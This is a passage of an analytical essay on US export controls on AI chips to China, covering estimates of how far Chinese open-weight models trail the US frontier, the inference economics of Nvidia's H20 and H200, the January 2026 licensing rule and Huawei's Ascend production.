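The dates support Heim and Allen on the narrow question, since a model trained on H800s can't show that banning the H800 doesn't work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests the controls had some effect. But Villasenor's doubt still applies in another form, because 2,048 chips is a small number. If Chinese buyers try to get 200,000 chips and the controls stop 99% of them, the remaining 1% is still enough to train a V3.

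### Measuring the gap

Later models are a better test because their developers worked under tighter export rules. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the frontier. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the successor to V3 and R1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of general ability. For cybersecurity, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports figures from AISI, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports figures from Epoch AI.

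| Data up to | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | 3 months, about 7 index points |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 index points |
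| July 2026 | Clark, from AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 93 days |

Epoch AI's index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day of the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for error, it resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled versions. This standard is generous to open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap for early 2026 grew from four months to six. The 8 points suggest a similar gap, since they are about the difference between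 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The comparison of countries gives a longer average partly because it goes back to when Meta, an American company, made many of the best open-weight models. China's gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are now open-weight, as Epoch AI points out, so the two comparisons increasingly cover the same models.

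CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by more than twelve. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's overall results were close to those of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

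CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so a reader might suspect CAISI of wanting to find a large gap. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was larger than any recent flagship from its Chinese rivals, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both at designing web pages on Arena, a site that compares models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American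 Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published cyber tests in which it was far behind the best closed models at attacking a simulated network and writing exploits. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall on exploits, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI did not give the gap in months, and they based K3's overall cyber rating only on the exploit benchmark, which has 41 tasks.

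They also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which makes sense for comparing capabilities. But an outside attacker has to use the public versions, which are built to refuse such work. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, so for that attacker the difference between K3 and the American models is smaller than the scores suggest.

Other estimates of K3's general ability fall between the headlines and the cyber results. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put it at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six, but thought it was closer in the later stages of training than in the first and largest stage. Raschka measured 95 days between the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on April 23, the first closed model with an equal or higher score, and the release of K3's weights.

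Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the same model with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. By the company's figures, it solved 65.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

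In cybersecurity, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro roughly matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the old ones. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, so open models are improving at about the same pace as closed ones. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a model with the cyber abilities that frontier models had last summer.

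### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models vary widely with the measurement used. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months using Artificial Analysis's index, while CAISI estimated eight months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, but much worse on tests that developers could not easily prepare for.

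| Benchmark in CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard security puzzles, selected by CAISI) | 32% | 71% |

*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, and some of the questions may end up in the training data. The public tests are also getting too easy to show differences between the best models. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on new work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from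 its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. Developers release models at intervals, so an open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that measuring from either closed model will overstate or understate the lag. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, was five months old, and GPT-5, with 150.0, was eight months old. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines and compare those, as CAISI does.

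The gap also grows every day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the model it matched when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither model had changed. Twelve of the 64 days passed between Moonshot launching its own service and releasing the weights.

A token limit can lower the score of a model that needs many tokens to finish a task. In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI limited agents to between half a million and a million tokens per task, a small fraction of what UK AISI allows in its network attack tests. An open-weight model can also look worse than it is if whoever installs it gets a setting wrong. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted.

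All these estimates cover only released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The gap between the models that leading American and Chinese companies have internally may therefore be larger than any figure in the table, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

### What the gap says about chips

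A gap of a few months measures the effect of chips only if chips are the main thing that makes models better, and the evidence for that has weakened. The gap is therefore weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, even though they were supposed to keep China from training such models at all.

Developers also improve models by finding methods that need less compute to produce the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. After eight months, a laboratory that knows the latest methods should be able to match an old frontier model with about 30% of its training compute, because 6^(8/12) is 3.3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in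 recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Kaplan's figure fits poorly with the original case for the controls, which relied on training runs continuing to grow. About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is far fewer than the millions of chips per model that Harithas thought possible by 2030. Most of those Claude models would also have fallen below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights.

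Better methods don't explain everything, however. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5 came out almost six months earlier and scored slightly higher, and Epoch estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Methods that improve sixfold a year would explain a factor of only 2.3 over those months. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and Kaplan says that public estimates of his own company's training compute have typically been too high, so the true ratio may be smaller. Moonshot may also have been unusually efficient, or public benchmarks may overstate its model's ability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

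A comparison with American open-weight models also suggests that chips alone are not enough. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet by Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out in December 2026, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Ergo may not be the best model an American company could publish, since the leading ones prefer to keep their strongest models closed.

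Chips still matter, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips as well. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas, but it can copy the ones that have worked elsewhere. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, DeepSeek knew what to aim for and didn't have to repeat all of OpenAI's failures. If this is how the Chinese laboratories keep up, the controls could be keeping them behind without ever making the gap much longer than the time it takes to copy.

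The gap might also be about the same without any controls. The measurements can't test this, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unrestricted access to chips. The gap narrowed after May 2024 while the rules became stricter, but Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought under the earlier, looser rules.

### No comparison holds inference equal

The ideal test of whether inference can replace better models would give both sides the same amount of compute and count what each got done. None of the estimates does this. CAISI comes closest, giving every model in its agent tests the same supporting software and token budget. But a token from a large model takes more compute than a token from a small one, and the American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't convert tokens into compute. AISI limits models to 100 million tokens,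 but they use different amounts within that limit.

The general indexes control for inference compute even less. In the data behind Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, GPT-5.5 has the same score at its lowest and highest reasoning settings because the index gives each model a single score. In the October 2025 data, which still separated the settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. That 4.4-point difference was more than half the average gap between open and closed models at the time.

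Moonshot reported K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically meant using many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests, according to thezvi. The published gaps therefore already reflect some of the extra inference that is supposed to close them. Subtracting time from a four-month gap to account for test-time scaling counts part of the same compute twice. The closed models also have maximum-effort settings, so they benefit from extra inference too.

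If a model needs more tokens to reach the same benchmark score, a country with limited chips may be further behind in how much work it can do than the score suggests.

Low prices for Chinese models don't remove the problem. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, on questions that both could answer. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Prices include profit margins and discounts, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing a model uses. But they don't suggest that Chinese models need only a small fraction of the inference compute to reach the same ability. China would still need a similar number of chips to do a similar amount of work, plus enough memory to hold a model as large as K3.

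## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips limited for training but useful for inference

A chip can be poor at training and still good at inference, because the two jobs put different demands on it. When BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, it limited arithmetic speed but not memory. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory.

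### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each block of weights from memory once and apply it to every token. The chip does a lot of arithmetic per fetch, so its arithmetic speed limits this stage. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer. Memory bandwidth limits this stage because the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token and does only about two operations with each weight. According to Somala, chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating text, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

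Take a model with 16 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, which comes to 32 GB. A 10,000-token prompt requires 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. At peak speed, that takes an H100 about a third of a second and an H20 about 2.2 seconds. For the answer, the limit with a single user is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes (TB, or trillion bytes) per second, so it can generate at most 125 tokens per second. The H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, which limits it to about 105 tokens. The H20 is therefore 19% faster at generating tokens, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

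Besides the weights, the chip has to read the key-value cache, which stores some intermediate results for each token the model has processed or generated so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip reads all of it for every new token. Somala points out that on long tasks the cache can become larger than the weights. Test-time scaling often produces very long texts, so it makes memory even more important.

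### How the H20 fitted under the limits

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Tokens per second in the example | 125 | 105 | 150 |

The 2023 rule's lower tier, for less powerful chips, began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia made the H20 from the same design as the H100 but disabled much of its arithmetic capacity. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

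Unlike the H20, which Nvidia cut down for export, the H200 has the H100's full arithmetic speed. It also has more and faster memory than the H100, so it is better at inference and at least as good at training. A rule that counts only TPP treats the H100 and H200 the same.

The H20 can also train models, but slowly. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H20s would need about 16 weeks for a training run of the size Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The same number of H100s or H200s would need about two and a half weeks.

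### When many users share a chip

The H20's advantage can disappear when a chip serves many users at once. In the example, an H20 takes 8 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so it can serve up to 37 users almost as quickly as one. With more users, its arithmetic units are fully occupied and its total output stays at about 4,600 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its output keeps rising, to about 31,000 tokens a second at almost 300 users.

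An operator can only serve that many users if all their conversations fit in the chip's memory. If the model's weights take up 32 GB and each conversation's cache takes up 1 GB, an H20 has room for 64 conversations, an H100 for 48 and an H200 for 109. When the memory is full, the chip has to read all of it for each round of new tokens, and the H20 again outperforms the H100.

Developers can change this balance by redesigning the model. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the cache by over 90%, according to Somala.

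| Most tokens per second, in total | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, ignoring the cache | 125 | 105 | 150 |
| As many users as fit, 1 GB of cache each | 2,700 | 2,000 | 3,700 |
| As many users as fit, 0.1 GB of cache each | 4,600 | 20,100 | 30,900 |

These are upper limits, since they leave out the time chips spend communicating and the extra arithmetic that long texts require, but they show why people disagree about how good the H20 is. Its output is a third higher than the H100's with large caches, but less than a quarter of the H100's with small ones. DeepSeek's compression raises the H100's output far more than the H20's. Somala expects processing very long texts to remain limited by memory even with the compression, which would favor the H20 for long reasoning and for agents.

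Mixture-of-experts models make sharing less efficient. Different users' tokens pass through different parts of the model, so the chip has to read more of the weights in each round.

### How many chips it takes to hold Kimi K3

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but the operator has to keep all of them within reach. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Many operators compress weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, for inference:

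2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 TB

That fills 15 H20s, 18 H100s or 10 H200s before counting any memory for conversations. Ten H200s would have only 10 GB to spare. Nvidia's data-center chips usually come in servers of eight, so an operator would probably use two servers of H20s or H200s, or three of H100s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server in October. At that price, two would cost about $1.8 million. The model is free to download, but running it at a useful speed takes a lot of hardware, most of which is subject to US export controls.

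A patient user can manage with much slower memory. Ordinary server memory is cheap and not export-controlled, and a good server can read it at about 0.5 TB per second. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, or 37 GB at 8 bits, so such a server could generate up to about 13 tokens per second for one user. That may be enough for someone working on a single cyberattack, but it is far too slow for a company with millions of customers.

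### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024, according to a estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Somala cites, and most of them probably went to China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send more. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials thus restricted inference chips by the properties that make them useful, but only in a notice to Nvidia. They cited the risk that China would use the chips in a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had argued that such sales already broke the rules on supercomputers, and it also wanted a new rule specifically for inference chips.

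Because of the requirement, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments. Its H20 sales for the quarter were $4.6 billion.

The Trump administration changed course in the summer as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China, in an arrangement TIMEWELL (2026) dates to August. The payment did not limit how many chips China could buy or how it used them. Beijing was the larger obstacle to sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

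### The January 2026 rule

President Trump then agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X is close to them, with a bandwidth of 6.0 TB/s and a TPP that Tom's Hardware calculates as 20,800. BIS named both chips as examples, so it may have chosen the limits so that both would qualify.

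The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 had exposed, but it is generous. In April 2025, a chip that could read 4.0 TB a second from memory needed a license, and licenses were hard to get. Nine months later, a chip could read memory over 60% faster and still have a chance of approval. BIS set no limit on memory capacity, although applicants have to report it. Six MI325Xs, with 256 GB each, could hold Kimi K3.

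The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- China and Macau together can receive at most half as much computing power, in the form of that product, as American customers have received since it went on sale.
- A laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
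- The chips must not serve military users, including over a network, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places, such as Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips can't pass on models trained on them to users the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

The cap limits a product's sales to China to half its American sales, so an exporter can't use this procedure for a new chip made only for China, as the H20 was. But each product has its own cap, so exporters could sell China more computing power by selling several products. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to IFP. Nvidia could fill those orders only if American customers had received at least four million.

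The rule covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports from anywhere else.

### What reached China

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each around August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach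 China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

Two people told Reuters that a further 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, enough for only about 80,000 H200s at about $30,000 each. The estimate may be too high, or Nvidia may not have counted many of the chips as sold.

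On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had issued new export rules the day before. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips, such as the B300, remain barred.

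Even the small deliveries are useful. A company running 10,000 H200s at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months, more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. But the deliveries are far too small to run AI for a whole economy. In the earlier example, solving a hundred million hard problems a day would take about 2.3 million H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s.

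Chinese companies have also turned to a weaker chip that they can still buy, Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation graphics card. 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026) lists its memory as 84 GB and its bandwidth as 1.4 TB/s, about a third of the H20's. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Together, those cards would have about as much memory bandwidth as a million H20s. Seventeen of the cards, costing about $194,000, could hold Kimi K3, though they would run it more slowly than two H200 servers.

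So companies could again build a lot of inference capacity from chips that the rules allow, if they could get them. Nvidia's production limits the supply of this card more than American law does. Nvidia told its partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10% of what they had ordered, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put deliveries over the next few months at only tens of thousands of cards.

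### Would sales keep China dependent on American chips?

The main argument for selling these chips to China is that Chinese developers will otherwise learn to do without American technology. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to another company's chips takes months of work that developers have no reason to do if they stay with Nvidia. Those who move to Huawei find faults in its software and help fix them, which makes the next customer's move easier. Huawei can also spend their money on developing better chips. Huang defended this position for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

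Opponents reply that Beijing wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. The events of 2026 mostly support them. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing let in only a small number. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they might get fewer than 200,000 in total for training, and that they should favor Chinese chips for inference. Under that policy, China gets foreign chips for the work its own chips do worst and keeps the larger inference market for its own industry. Sales on those terms would do little to keep customers away from Huawei, and they may not reduce its revenue if it can already sell every chip it makes.

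The companies would prefer to buy more from Nvidia. The asking price of an H200 server in China roughly tripled in a year, and the orders for three million graphics cards came after Beijing had made its wishes known. If Beijing relaxed its limits, much of the dependence on Nvidia might return. But buyers also have to consider whether the supply is reliable. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and Nvidia stopped selling the H200 less than a year after the government opened the way for sales. A company planning a data center would be wise to make its software work on Chinese chips too. Huang has said that the restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, so Nvidia would now have to win back customers who were forced to find alternatives.

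### Inference chips and the growth of capability

The argument against selling these chips is that inference is now one of the main ways AI becomes more capable. Somala makes this case for reasoning models, agents and AI systems that help with AI research. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model has to write answers. A chip like the H20 can do that part well, though it is slow at the rest.

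One objection is that a ban comes too late, since China already has perhaps a million H20s as well as older chips. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance, so those stocks will stay useful for years. He sees this as a reason to ban inference chips early, because every chip that gets through will last a long time. His argument is sound, but it also means that a ban would slow the growth of China's capacity while leaving existing capacity in place. A ban would do very little against a project that needs only a few servers. It would most affect mass deployment, where companies need new chips every year to keep up with demand.

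IFP also argues that making H200s for China leaves fewer chips for American buyers. It calculates that the production capacity used for each H200 could instead have made newer B200s with 1.7 times the processing performance. The January rule is supposed to prevent this by requiring exporters to certify that they aren't diverting capacity. But IFP notes that the reported orders were far larger than the 700,000 H200s Nvidia then had in stock, and that Huang said in January that Nvidia had restarted its supply chain to make more. If Nvidia made all 600,000 of the chips reported in Hong Kong for this trade, American buyers lost the equivalent of about a million H200s by IFP's ratio. The loss would be smaller if some of the chips came from existing stock, and China gains nothing from them while they stay in storage.

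## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's shortage of computing capacity

The main legal substitute for an Nvidia chip in China is a Chinese chip, most often an Ascend, designed by the telecommunications company Huawei. American sanctions cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces.

### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

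Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. It can perform up to 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,000 × 4 = 8,000. That is about half the TPP of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. The B300, also from Nvidia, has a TPP of 54,000.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
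| TPP | about 12,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,824 | 54,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |

The 950PR has cheap, slow memory, and Huawei designed it for reading prompts (prefill). The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has HBM and is better suited to writing answers. It has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times the TPP, so China will soon make a better inference chip than the one Washington blocked in April 2025.

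Both versions are slower at arithmetic than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire took this as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. He also reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100 in practice, although it has about 80% of the H100's TPP.

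The B300's advantage over the 950DT is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers, per dollar, 3.4 times as much arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth.

### What limits production

Each Ascend chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and memory to supply them with data. Until recently Huawei got most of both from abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei ordered them through another company, which Epoch AI identifies as Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to carry out basic checks. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so three million would make 1.5 million chips, equivalent on paper to about 1.2 million H100s. RAND estimates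 about a million. The US government tightened its rules in January 2025, and Huawei has been using up its stock since.

Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Chipmakers use lithography machines to project patterns of light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and adds chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to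 finished chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. If defects occur at random, with an average of D per square millimeter, the share of dies with area A that work, called the yield, is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a defect density (D) of 0.0026 per square millimeter. At that density, only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (about 665 square millimeters) would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's (about 400). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies from each one, which is probably why it accepted a slower chip.

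Making logic dies may no longer be the main constraint on Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. But Huawei has to compete for those wafers with other companies that rely on SMIC, including the chip designer Cambricon, which hoped to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

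Memory is the tighter limit. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Nvidia's chips. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but word of the plan had leaked in July, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the meantime. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to grow to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

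Epoch AI works out Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each chip. The last column converts its figures into H100s by TPP.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
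| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Only one in six Ascend chips therefore uses Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

McGuire's estimate for the Council on Foreign Relations has become the standard one in the debate. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by each chip's total processing performance (TPP), and deliberately assumed Huawei would make more chips than most analysts expected.

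| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends, generous assumption | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

With half as many Ascends, which McGuire thought more realistic, the share was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

The generous assumption for 2025 was about right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis figure of 805,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases and matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's share of computing capacity is just under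 4%, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

Even 1.5 million chips may be an overestimate. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for the year, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each. Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion also works out to only $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million, which is plausible only if the 950PR is much cheaper than the 950DT.

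TPP is a poor measure of inference capacity, as the H20 showed. Adding up the memory bandwidth of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate gives Huawei the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is somewhat higher than its share by TPP.

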